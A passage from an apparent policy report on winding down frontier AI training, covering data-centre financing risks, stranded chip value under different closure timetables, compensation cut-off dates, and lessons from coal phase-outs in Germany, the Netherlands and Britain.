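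*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) uses the companies' filings to set out what must happen before Nvidia makes its main payment. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in the financial year that begins on 31 January 2028. The tenant must then default and the notice periods in the lease must run out. Nvidia also gets time to check the claim.

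If governments banned frontier training in 2027, none of these guarantees would yet be in force, so a lender to a half-built site could not rely on them. Even after they took effect, a ban alone would not oblige Nvidia to pay, because the guarantees cover a tenant that becomes insolvent or misses its payments. If the lease allowed OpenAI to leave after a change in the law, Nvidia might have no default to cover.

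Perera notes that a landlord can also sell an Ohio building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. If the tenant then failed, Nvidia's money could go to the previous owner while the buyer and its bank were left with the building. No landlord appears to have done this yet.

### When many loans depend on one tenant

Lenders usually spread their risk by lending to many projects, but this helps little if the same few companies rent all of them. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* describes a November 2026 working paper by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su on this problem. They mapped the financing obligations between AI companies in mid-2026 and modelled an expansion in which debt paid for nearly 60% of the cost. In a simulated future with low productivity, private losses were roughly 30% lower when missed payments could not spread between key companies.

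This estimate is the closest AI counterpart to the test by Battiston and colleagues. It suggests that a planner who added up each project's losses separately would miss nearly a third of the total, but it comes from one model of an expansion that hasn't happened yet. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su also found that existing exposures have substantial equity behind them, so shareholders would absorb considerable losses before lenders lost anything. That protection would shrink if companies borrowed as heavily as they do in the model.

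In what the Fed calls circular financing, a chipmaker or hyperscaler invests in a smaller AI company, which spends the money on the investor's chips or computing. Fed governor Michael Barr put such investments at more than $100 billion in a November speech quoted in Richter (2026). If frontier training became illegal, the investor's sales to the smaller company and the value of its shares in that company would probably both fall. Alphabet and Amazon, for instance, own stakes in Anthropic and supply its computing.

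Lenders are exposed to the same customers. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports that hyperscalers use customers' long-term contracts as collateral for loans, and gives Oracle's $300 billion deal with OpenAI as an example. A limit that reduced OpenAI's need for computing could therefore weaken the collateral behind Oracle's loans, even if Oracle did no frontier training.

### Why the central banks' totals differ

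The Fed's report of 13 November contains its first section on how companies finance data centres. The $680 billion of new debt raised in one year is about five times what companies issued for this purpose in all of 2023. The stock of computing-related public debt still outstanding is larger, at more than $1.1 trillion by the Fed's estimate. Private loans would add to that, but they are harder to count.

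The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Leases that have not yet begun account for over $1 trillion. The other $2 trillion or more consists of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. If a limit on training reduced a hyperscaler's need for electricity, the hyperscaler would still owe payments under a take-or-pay contract, so it would bear the loss instead of the power company, provided it stayed solvent.

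Five days after the Fed's report, the European Central Bank (ECB) published an estimate of more than $4 trillion. It covers the same seven companies plus Anthropic, and Lichtenberg notes that the two central banks also used different methods. It is unclear how much of the gap between the estimates comes from each difference.

Press reports add to the confusion over debt. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, says the Fed's $3 trillion includes debt, but Barr gives the seven companies' debt separately and expects it to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) evidently adds the two figures to get its headline total. Moody's, a credit rating agency, gives a much lower figure, reported in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Moody's counted only leases, at fewer companies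 and six months earlier.

| Who counted | Companies | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 5, at the end of 2025 | Leases not yet begun | $662 billion |
| Federal Reserve | 7, in mid-2026 | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| The Irish Times | The same 7 | The Fed's total plus recorded debt | $3.8 trillion |
| ECB | 8, in mid-2026 | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |

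The Fed did not discount its figures, and it warns that they are not directly comparable with debt. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to an undiscounted total, but at a discount rate of 6% it is worth about $9.7 billion today. The lease is therefore about as heavy a burden as a $9.7 billion loan, although it looks about 50% larger.

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion. Purchase and supply contracts made up $1.93 trillion and leases $1.14 trillion. Guarantees for other companies came to only $115 billion, about 4% of the total, or 7% with the Ohio guarantee Nvidia signed in August. The total includes both Meta's rent and its guarantee for the same buildings in Louisiana. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts includes energy and content, some of which presumably has little to do with AI.

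So $3 trillion is the most these seven companies might have to pay under all their contracts. A limit on frontier training would strand much less, because companies could still use many of the leased buildings to run models for users. The total also leaves out the commitments of other tenants, such as OpenAI's rent in Ohio, even though a limit might affect those tenants most.

The largest American banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities. That total includes the full value of loans to utilities, although a loan to a utility with a million household customers would be fairly safe under a training limit. Euro-area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain by June, including €11 billion not yet drawn, according to UA.News' *ECB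 warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The two totals cover such different groups of borrowers that their ratio means little.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that a fall in the value of AI assets would not materially hurt euro-area banks directly, but could affect them through their strong links with funds and other non-banks. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that deeper links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans.

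### Losses from forced sales

Barr worries less about lenders' losses on data centres than about how heavily indebted investors would react to falling prices. In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), quoted by Richter, he noted that debt still pays for a limited part of the boom and said he was "less concerned about direct losses". But hedge funds have borrowed heavily to buy shares, and a sharp fall in share prices could force many of them to sell at once.

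For example, a hedge fund with $10 billion of its own money might borrow $30 billion to buy $40 billion of shares. Its broker requires the fund's own money to be at least a quarter of the value of the shares. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $36 billion and the fund has $6 billion of its own left. That supports only $24 billion of shares, so the fund has to sell $12 billion of them. These sales, three times the fund's $4 billion loss, push prices down further and may force other funds to sell. The shares a fund sells may be unrelated to AI.

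Barr pointed out that investors may sell more widely when they can't tell which firms hold the risk. The ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Direct losses to euro-area institutions were limited, but insurers and pension funds could lose more as the prices of shares, high-yield bonds and risky loans fell. Much the same institutions carried a substantial part of the oil and gas losses in Semieniuk and Holden's work.

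Barr's emphasis seems right for now, since the oil slump of 2014–2015 and the coal bankruptcies both caused large losses without a wider crisis. But it may become outdated, because his reassurance depends on the debt being limited, and the debt is growing quickly.

All these reports analyse a market reversal, in which AI earns less than investors hoped, and none analyses a legal limit on training. Schroeder reports that 87% of the 23 people the Fed surveyed named AI as a risk. Their concerns included cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing earnings. With so few respondents, the percentage is a rough guide even to opinion in finance.

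A legal limit could be better or worse for lenders than a market reversal. Demand for inference might stay strong, or even rise if customers could no longer wait for better models, which would support the value of data centres. But the Fed expects the largest technology companies to absorb some of the losses in a downturn, partly because they would still owe rent on space they no longer needed. A new law could release some of them from those leases, and lenders to the data centres' owners would then take losses they would have avoided in a market reversal.

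If earnings disappointed, as in the ECB's account, hyperscalers would gradually have to record the debt behind their data centres, whereas a law could change the value of every training site on the day it was announced, or earlier if the news leaked.

Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed has begun modelling several futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment. Its staff could add a ban on frontier training to the list. They would need information that isn't in the published totals, above all which leases and guarantees would still require someone to pay after the law changed.

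## Setting the timetable

Central banks have already modelled climate policy in the way that Warsh described. They compared early, gradual government action with late, sudden action, and found that starting early reduced output much less. In a wind-down of frontier training, extra years would reduce owners' losses only under certain conditions and would allow more of the training that the limit exists to prevent, so the climate result alone does not justify taking several years.

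### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and financial supervisors that study climate risk. Eight of them founded it in 2017, and by March 2025 it had 144 members, according to Carbon Tracker. The US Federal Reserve left in January 2025. Members use the network's scenarios to test whether banks and insurers could cope with climate change and climate policy. Each scenario is a consistent account of how the economy might develop if governments made certain choices. OMFIF's *Assessing the immediate climate financial risks in NGFS’ short-term scenarios* (2025) stresses that the scenarios are not forecasts.

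Modellers start a long-term scenario with a goal, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, and a date when policy begins to tighten. Models of energy, land use and climate calculate a cheap way to reach the goal and the carbon price it would take. This is a shadow price, a single number that stands in for all the taxes, bans and subsidies governments might use. A separate model of the world economy, called NiGEM, estimates the effects on output, inflation and interest rates. The two kinds of model can produce different energy prices because they make different assumptions about supply and demand, as NGFS (2025) explains in a guide to the scenarios.

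Whether a scenario is orderly or disorderly depends on when policy starts and how quickly it tightens. If two countries both want a carbon price of $120 in 2030, one might start in 2025 and add $20 a year, while the other waits until 2028 and adds $40 a year. The owner of a power station in the second country then has half as long to adapt, and may have bought a new boiler in 2027, before the carbon price began.

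In May 2025 the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which run to 2030. In "Highway to Paris", governments raise carbon taxes gradually and in coordination, and put 80% of the revenue into green technology. World GDP in 2030 is about 0.4% below the baseline, according to BBVA Research (2025). In "Sudden Wake-Up Call", strict policy arrives three years late and without warning, and GDP is 1.3% below the baseline. Unemployment rises by 1.3 percentage points. The chance that a power company defaults on its debts rises by more than 10 points, because power companies borrow heavily to pay for expensive plant. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year, so the difference in GDP between the two scenarios is about $1 trillion a year.

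The network attributes the larger loss to abrupt, uncoordinated policy and insufficient public investment in substitutes for fossil fuels. The two scenarios differ in both respects, so the gap of 0.9 points is not due to delay alone. A country that started late but spent generously on substitutes would presumably have a loss between the two.

The first cause applies fairly well to AI, because a ban on frontier training could surprise lenders as badly as a sudden carbon tax would. The second applies less well, because the chips can already be used for inference on existing models instead, without any public investment.

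### What the models leave out

Carbon Tracker faults the short-term scenarios for excluding climate tipping points, ignoring the effects of fossil-fuel subsidies and oversimplifying the risk of government default, although states that depend on oil revenue are badly exposed. The NGFS also attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so a bank can use them to estimate how bad a sudden transition might be but not how likely it is. BBVA Research's *NGFS Short-Term Scenarios* (2025) adds that some of the narratives are outdated and don't reflect how far countries' policies have recently diverged.

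The most damaging criticism for anyone studying stranded assets is that oil prices rise in all the older, long-term scenarios, even where demand falls. Mike Coffin of Carbon Tracker called this "very surprising", since he would expect falling demand to lower the price. In the sell-out modelled by Mercure and colleagues, falling prices caused much of the damage. A model in which prices rise could leave out most of what producers lose, and a model of an AI limit would have the same flaw if it held the rent for chips constant.

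GDP is also a poor guide to financial losses because, as Carbon Tracker puts it, "Investors own stocks and bonds, not GDP." Bank of England staff (2026) estimate that if investors rapidly repriced shares and bonds for climate risk, prices could move as much as in recent episodes of market stress. This is a severe case, but it would be hard to predict from a 1.3% fall in output.

The long-term scenarios also rely on a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Kotz and colleagues for their estimates of weather damage. Other researchers criticised the paper, and *Nature* retracted it in December 2025. NGFS (2025) had already warned users about the criticism and noted that the short-term scenarios do not use the paper, so the figures of 0.4% and 1.3% are unaffected.

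A sixth set of long-term scenarios, Phase VI, should replace the 2024 set. NGFS (2025) promised it for 2026. The Potsdam Institute (PIK) is one of the modelling groups, and in early September its project page, *NGFS VI (BdF)*, still described the update as future work. The network does not appear to have released it by the end of November.

Nobody seems to have built a pair of scenarios like these for a limit on AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated that a decline in AI investment could lower world GDP by 0.4% by 2028, according to Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). But the estimate is for a decline caused by the market rather than by a limit, and its single figure does not separate a slow decline from a sudden one.

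### What three years of waiting saves

Owners benefit from a slow timetable partly because their assets wear out in the meantime. Letting assets wear out without replacing them is called run-off. Suppose a company bought chips for $10 billion two years ago, $20 billion last year and $40 billion today, and writes off a sixth of the purchase price each year (straight-line depreciation over six years). The three batches are now worth $6.7 billion, $16.7 billion and $40 billion in its accounts. If the chips had no other use, an order to close today would strand about $63 billion of book value.

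If the company instead stops buying chips today and closes in three years, the three batches will be worth $1.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $20 billion by then, and the stranded book value falls to $28 billion. Waiting helps the owner of the coal plant from the opening example far less. The plant's book value of $450 million falls by only $30 million a year, so it will be $360 million after three years.

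The saving depends on freezing chip purchases. If the company keeps buying $40 billion of chips in each of the next two years, it will have $88 billion of book value to lose at the end of the third, more than if it had closed at once. If it keeps doubling its purchases, as it has done so far, it will have $215 billion to lose. A government that announced a closure date three years ahead without limiting chip purchases could easily make the loss bigger.

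The table gives the stranded book value for three timetables and three chip lifetimes, in billions of dollars.

| Timetable | Six-year life | Five-year life | Two-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close today | 63 | 62 | 50 |
| Freeze purchases, close in three years | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Buy $40 billion a year for two more years, close in three | 88 | 76 | 20 |

If chips have a two-year life, a three-year freeze before closure strands nothing, because every chip is fully written off by then. The lifetime hardly changes the cost of closing today, since most of the chips are new, but it greatly affects how much waiting reduces that cost.

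### How long a chip lasts

The six-year figure comes from company accounts. Microsoft and Alphabet write off their servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five. Amazon cut the life of some hardware from six years to five because of "an increased pace of technology development", according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. Analysts at SiliconANGLE expect the other hyperscalers to settle on five years too.

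The two-year figure is an IMF estimate that the ECB has cited. The investor Michael Burry puts the chips' useful life at two or three years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. An analyst named Brightman estimates a useful life of about three years, according to Fortune (2026). By his figures, an H100 chip made $36,000 of profit in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

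The hardware lasts much longer. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's cloud kept its V100s for eight years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) also cites a research cluster where technicians replaced fewer than 1% of the H100s each year.

These figures mostly measure different things. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. But an owner who has already bought the chip cannot recover the purchase price by switching it off. A chip that loses $4,400 by this measure may still earn more than its electricity and maintenance cost, in which case the owner will keep it running. So a closure in year four could cost the owner some income even on the pessimistic view.

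On the other hand, a chip earns most of its money early, which straight-line depreciation ignores. After three years of run-off, the chips in the example would probably be worth well under the $28 billion in the accounts, though more than nothing. Blockworks reports that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. This is only weak evidence against the shortest lifetimes, because most AI chips are still young and the revenue also has to cover power and staff. As Rajgopal says, the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment paid off.

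Buildings wear out far more slowly than chips. If the same company also owned $30 billion of new data-centre buildings and wrote them off over 30 years, their book value would still be $27 billion after three years. A 15-year lease would have 12 years of rent left. The loans also outlast the chips. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), an ECB analysis, lists this mismatch among the resemblances to the 2008 crisis, according to Lichtenberg. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that hyperscalers now account for nearly 8% of the safer, investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run. After three years of run-off, a company could therefore have disposed of most of its chips but still owe most of its debt.

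### The harm done by waiting

Waiting saves the company $35 billion but allows three more years of frontier training. For coal, a government can estimate the harm from a similar delay quite well. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the damage, so three more years of burning coal do roughly three times as much harm as one.

Suppose the coal plant emits 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne at about $190. Running the plant for three more years would cause about $1.7 billion of damage while reducing the owner's write-off by $90 million. The damage may be even larger, because Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a scientific review that found earlier estimates much too low.

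So even for coal, the owner's write-off is a poor reason to wait. A better reason is that people need the electricity, and building another source takes years. Frontier training meets no comparable immediate need, because if it stopped tomorrow, users would still have the models they use today. They would miss out on better models later, which could be a serious loss if, for example, those models would have sped up medical research. But any limit would cause that loss, and a slower timetable would only postpone it.

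Supporters of a limit also worry that a single training run could produce a system that people cannot control. On this view, the danger does not build up gradually, as it does with coal emissions. A hundred runs might do no harm and the next might be disastrous, and closing the data centre could not then reverse the harm, because the model might already have been copied elsewhere. One run too many might therefore do permanent damage, whereas coal policy can recover from a plant that closes three years late.

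A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much waiting adds to the chance of disaster. Assume that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. If waiting three years saves $35 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 0.035% chance of disaster, or about one in 2,900. If an abrupt limit also cost the world $1 trillion, similar to the gap between the two NGFS scenarios, the break-even chance would rise to about 1%. The $1 trillion assumption favors waiting, because it is based on the cost of rebuilding the world's energy system.

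People who put the risk at several per cent would stop at once on either figure, while those who put it at one in a million would take the three years or reject the limit altogether. The calculation can't settle which estimate is right, and it doesn't work if the disaster is human extinction, which has no sensible price. But it does show that the financial argument for going slowly holds only if the risk is tiny, and a government that believed the risk was tiny would have little reason to impose a limit at all.

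A stronger argument for some delay is that inspectors need time to find clusters and learn how to check them, and a ban that nobody can verify may move training out of sight. This is a reason to stop the largest known runs first, because only a few companies can carry them out, and to extend the ban to smaller clusters as inspectors become able to check them.

### Stopping on one date and paying on others

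The use of an asset and the payments for it don't have to end together, though much of the case for going slowly assumes they do. A government could stop frontier training on one day and pay the owners over the following years. Germany did something similar when it agreed to compensate the utility RWE in instalments.

If the government fully compensated the company that has $63 billion of stranded chips, paying in instalments would make the cost easier for a public budget to carry but wouldn't reduce it. Six equal instalments of $10.6 billion, one at the end of each year, add up to the full amount, but at a discount rate of 6% they are worth only about $52 billion today. To make up for the wait, the government would have to pay $12.9 billion a year, or $77 billion in all.

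Write-downs are harder to spread over time. When a new law makes an asset less useful, American accounting rules require the company to check whether the asset's future income still covers its book value. If it does not, the company has to write the asset down immediately. An enforceable promise of compensation helps, unlike a minister's vague promise of fair treatment, because the company can normally record the money it is owed.

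Supervisors can spread a loss's effect on banks' regulatory capital over several years, even when the accounts show the whole loss at once. From 2018, a new accounting standard forced European banks to recognise loan losses earlier, and the European Union let them phase the effect into their regulatory capital over five years. Banks that had lent to stranded data centres could get similar treatment. That would reduce the pressure to cut lending suddenly, but it would also make weak banks look healthier than they were.

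Separate dates cannot protect everyone. Share prices would fall on the day of the announcement, and the indebted hedge funds that worry Barr would have to sell that week. Chipmakers would lose orders, and builders would lose work on half-finished sites. A data-centre owner might also have to pay its lenders every quarter while the government paid it once a year. The owner would then need a bridging loan unless the government's instalments matched the debt payments.

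Owners would also ask whether a later government would keep paying. The government could address this by giving them bonds on the day training stops, which they could hold to maturity, sell or pledge to their lenders. The compensation would then no longer depend on an annual budget vote.

So the reply rebuts the claim that training has to continue because chips and loans take years to pay off. It is less help to the workers and suppliers who depend on new construction, because they lose their income when purchases stop, and even the gradual timetable works only if purchases stop at the start.

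### The rush before a deadline

Announcing a limit before it takes effect gives companies time to respond. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described the danger for fossil fuels in 2008 and called it the green paradox. An oil owner can sell a barrel now or keep it in the ground. If governments promise to tighten climate policy later, waiting becomes less attractive, so owners sell more now. The price falls, people burn more oil, and emissions rise before the policy begins.

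For example, a barrel might earn $50 of profit today or $80 in ten years. At an interest rate of 4%, the $80 is worth $54 today, so the owner waits. If the owner expects a tax of $20 a barrel by then, the later profit falls to $60, which is worth about $41 today, so the owner sells now.

The evidence is mixed. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf studied the American Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 and which took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell between those dates, as Sinn's theory predicts. They found some evidence that power stations burned more coal, but none that they burned more of the high-sulphur coal the programme would penalise most. Long-term contracts and other regulation probably limited the power stations' response.

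Derek Lemoine found a clearer effect in coal futures. Coal prices rose when a climate bill collapsed in the US Senate in April 2010, apparently because owners went back to storing coal for later. He estimated that the prospect of the bill had added over 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. This is a small effect, about what the coal plant in the example would emit in four years.

The paradox also leaves out investment. A company that expects a strict policy may sell its existing oil faster, but it has less reason to build a new power station that takes 40 years to pay off. In 2018, Nico Bauer and colleagues put both effects into two models of the world's energy system. In the models, companies began avoiding new coal plants about ten years before the policy took effect, and this outweighed the extra burning.

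Sinn's original mechanism barely applies to AI, because owners have no stored computing to sell early. But companies could still rush in other ways, such as by moving capacity from other work to training. In the earlier illustration, 40 units of capacity train frontier models and 60 do other work. If owners switched 20 of those 60 units to training for the last six months, they could do 50% more training in that period.

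Developers would also have a strong motive to finish models just before a ban, because a finished model stays useful afterward. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month and a better one would normally replace it after eight months, so it earns $8 billion in total. If a three-year ban starts just after the developer finishes it, no better model arrives, and it could earn up to $36 billion. Rivals with equally good models would compete some of that away, but the timing would still be very valuable. An oil owner gets no such bonus for selling the last legal barrel. The rush could therefore be worse for AI than for oil, and it would consist of the activity that the limit targets.

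Governments could remove developers' incentive to hurry by leaving no gap between announcing limits and enforcing them. If the full treaty needs months of preparation, they could announce an interim ceiling that applies the same day, for example by banning any training run larger than those already completed. They could also refuse to allow the release of any model whose training began after the announcement.

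### Cut-off dates for compensation

Compensation can also cause a rush to buy chips. If the government promises to pay book value for every chip a company holds on the closing date, buying more before then carries almost no risk, because the company earns what it can from them and the public covers the rest. In the example where purchases continue at $40 billion a year, chips bought after the announcement account for $60 billion of the $88 billion stranded at the end.

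A cut-off date removes this incentive, because the government announces that it will pay only for assets bought before that date. If the cut-off were the day of the announcement, the same company could claim at most $28 billion. It would probably also stop buying most of the chips, which would achieve much of the freeze that run-off depends on.

Germany has used such dates in both of its energy exits. Its coal law took effect in August 2020 and bars new coal plants unless they already had a permit on 29 January of that year, the day the cabinet approved the bill, so nobody could get a new permit while the bill was in parliament. In the nuclear exit, the constitutional court ruled in 2016 that operators deserved some compensation for money they had spent relying on an earlier extension of their plants' lives. The law that followed covers investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament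 passed the extension, and 16 March 2011, just after the Fukushima accident, by which time the government had reversed course.

The nuclear case is a warning for an AI limit because its outcome depended on what the government had encouraged. An administration that urges companies to build data centres, and whose president vows never to "stifle" AI, would find it hard to argue later that buyers should have expected a limit. A cut-off in late 2026 would need a formal announcement, since open letters and draft treaties would probably not be enough.

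Governments also have to choose the right event for the cut-off date to apply to, because companies order chips long before delivery. If the cut-off applied to delivery, a company could lose compensation for chips it was already bound to buy. If it applied to signing, companies might backdate contracts, or sign large ones quickly whenever a limit looked likely. Governments could reduce both problems by requiring companies to register big orders now, alongside the reports of chip-hours. They could then apply the cut-off to the date of registration, and pay only for orders that a company could not have cancelled.

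## Choosing how to close capacity and keep it closed

Once a government has set closure dates, it has to choose how to make owners comply. Governments have closed coal plants by negotiating contracts with the owners, auctioning closure payments, banning coal from a set date, taxing carbon and buying plants out with low-cost public finance. AI capacity would pose different problems for each method, because a few companies control most of it, they owe money to many lenders, the sites are in several countries, and the chips are small enough to move by lorry.

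### Why Germany negotiated over lignite

In 2018 the German government appointed a Coal Commission with 31 members from industry, trade unions, environmental groups, research and the mining regions. It proposed ending coal power by 2038 at the latest, through negotiated closures for lignite and auctions for hard coal. Lignite is a soft brown coal with so little energy per tonne that companies burn it next to the mine, whereas hard coal has more energy and companies ship it worldwide.

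Germany also considered three other options, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which ruled on whether the payment to the utility RWE complied with EU subsidy rules. One was to rely on the EU's emissions trading system, in which power companies must hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. This would have cut emissions somewhere in Europe but not necessarily in Germany, and nobody could have planned the closures in advance.

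A national minimum price for carbon would have been just as unpredictable. A price set too low would close plants too slowly, and one set too high might close many at once. Lignite plants are also cheap to run, so a carbon price might push gas plants out of the market first. Germany rejected the last option, ordering closures from 2020 without compensation, as a stronger interference with property rights.

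An auction would not have worked for lignite because two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90% of the capacity. The plants also depended on neighbouring mines, and mining companies plan their excavations many years ahead. An auction might have closed the plants in an order that conflicted with those plans.

The government therefore negotiated a contract with RWE and LEAG, and parliament approved it in January 2021. The contract set closing dates and promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. The parties could amend it by mutual agreement, and in 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning coal in the Rhineland by 2030.

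A contract also suits a handful of hyperscalers, but Germany's took a long time. The Coal Commission started work in June 2018, and RWE received nothing until the European Commission ruled on its payment in December 2023. Hyperscalers expect a chip to last about that long, so governments would need to draft a standard contract for AI capacity before they agreed on a limit. The contract would also need more signatures than RWE's, because a hyperscaler can't promise to close a building that belongs to a special-purpose company and secures that company's loans.

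### Seven auctions for hard coal

Germany's hard-coal plants had many owners and no mines attached, so the government could make the owners compete. It used reverse auctions, in which the sellers who ask for the least money win. Each owner submitted a sealed bid naming the payment per megawatt (MW) of capacity it would accept to stop burning coal in its plant, and winners received the price they had bid (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, 2022).

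The law also gave owners reasons not to wait. The maximum bid fell from €165,000 per MW in the first round to €89,000 in the last. From the fifth round, if owners offered too little capacity, the regulator could cover the shortfall by ordering the oldest plants to stop burning coal, without paying their owners. Since 2024, these unpaid orders have been the only way it can close plants.

The table combines Scott and colleagues' results for the first four rounds with later results from Enerdata, an energy data company, and from the regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, in its *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

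| Round | Capacity wanted (MW) | Capacity bought (MW) | Maximum bid (€ per MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 6,047–150,000 |
| 2 (2021) | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0–59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 0–155,000 |
| 4 (2021) | 433 | 533 | 116,000 | 75,000–116,000 |
| 5 (2022) | 1,223 | 1,016 | 107,000 | 0–107,000 |
| 6 (2022) | 698 | 472 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
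| 7 (2023) | 542 | 280 | 89,000 | 45,000–85,200 |

The government bought out about 10.7 gigawatts at 41 sites. The prices imply a total cost of €680 million to €800 million. Three more plants, with a combined 1.4 gigawatts, received no payment when the regulator ordered them to stop burning coal.

Competition kept prices down while it lasted. In the first round, owners offered more capacity than the government wanted, and the average price was about €66,000. In the third round they offered too little, so every bidder won, and the average rose to about €103,000. It fell to €45,000 in the fifth round even though owners again offered too little, perhaps because they now feared closure without payment. But in the sixth round the only winner received the legal maximum, according to TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022).

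The regulator ranked bids by dividing each one by the plant's yearly emissions per megawatt, which had the odd effect of favouring plants that ran for many hours. Suppose a new plant runs for 5,000 hours a year and emits 3,750 tonnes per megawatt, while an old one runs for 1,500 hours and emits 1,425 tonnes. If the new plant's owner asks for €90,000 per megawatt and the old plant's owner asks for €45,000, the new plant wins at €24 a tonne against about €32, although closing it costs twice as much and it is cleaner per unit of electricity.

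Something like this happened in the first round. Three units that had opened in 2014 and 2015 made up about half of the capacity bought, while older plants stayed open and then ran longer hours. Scott and colleagues also suspect that a few owners kept loss-making plants open in the hope of a payment. Keeping a plant available costs about €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year, so a bid near the first round's maximum would have covered at least three years of that cost.

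An auction to retire chips would have the opposite problem with ranking. A government would want to remove the newest chips first, because they matter most for frontier training. But if it simply accepted the lowest bids per chip, owners would sell it their oldest ones and keep the rest. Dividing each bid by the chips' computing speed would help, and so would excluding chips that no longer earn enough to cover their electricity.

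Like RWE and LEAG, the hyperscalers are probably too few to compete properly in an auction. But the small clusters that the MIRI draft would also cover have many owners, including universities and small cloud companies. An auction could work for these owners while governments negotiated directly with the largest companies.

### The Dutch ban and its court cases

In 2019 the Netherlands banned burning coal for electricity by 2030, without paying plant owners for the lost use. RWE and Uniper, another German utility, had opened plants there in 2015 and 2016 and expected to burn coal in them for about 40 years. RWE claimed €1.4 billion in damages and Uniper €1 billion (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

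The District Court of The Hague rejected both claims in November 2022. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, it found that the ban infringed the companies' ownership but was lawful, because it was proportionate and the government had sufficiently considered their interests. The court also held that the companies should have foreseen a ban. Mining Weekly's *Energy giants lose bid to win compensation for forced coal plant closures* reports that the companies had argued that the state invited them to build the plants. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted compensation for bad investments.

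RWE and Uniper had also started cases under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors take a government to international arbitration. In 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declared RWE's case inadmissible under EU law, but the ruling didn't directly bind the arbitrators. By then the two cases had cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million, according to SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible*.

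This cost far less than the €2.4 billion the companies had claimed, but the Dutch government had given them about a decade's notice. A ban on frontier training with that much notice would strand few of today's chips, but it would also stop no training in the meantime. An immediate ban would be harder to defend in court, although the government could point out that owners may still use their chips for inference.

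The defence based on EU law would not help a government outside the EU, and investment treaties might let foreign owners of data centres bring similar claims against it. Countries that agreed on a limit could also agree that complying with it does not breach their investment treaties with one another. Owners from countries outside the agreement could still sue, so a government that pays them should ask them to waive such claims in return.

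### Britain's carbon price

In 2013 the United Kingdom added its own tax to the price of EU emission allowances. Power companies use their cheapest plants first, and the tax made coal plants the last to be used. From 2015 the tax was about £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.4, so the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power but only £7 to that of gas power.

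Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 5% in 2018, and the last coal plant closed in September 2024. Britain did not compensate owners for closing their plants. Britain's carbon tax contributed to the decline, but so did pollution rules, which had already closed some plants, and the government's 2015 announcement that it would end coal power by 2025. Scott and colleagues write that Britain's unions, utilities and heavy industry had less power to resist the tax than Germany's.

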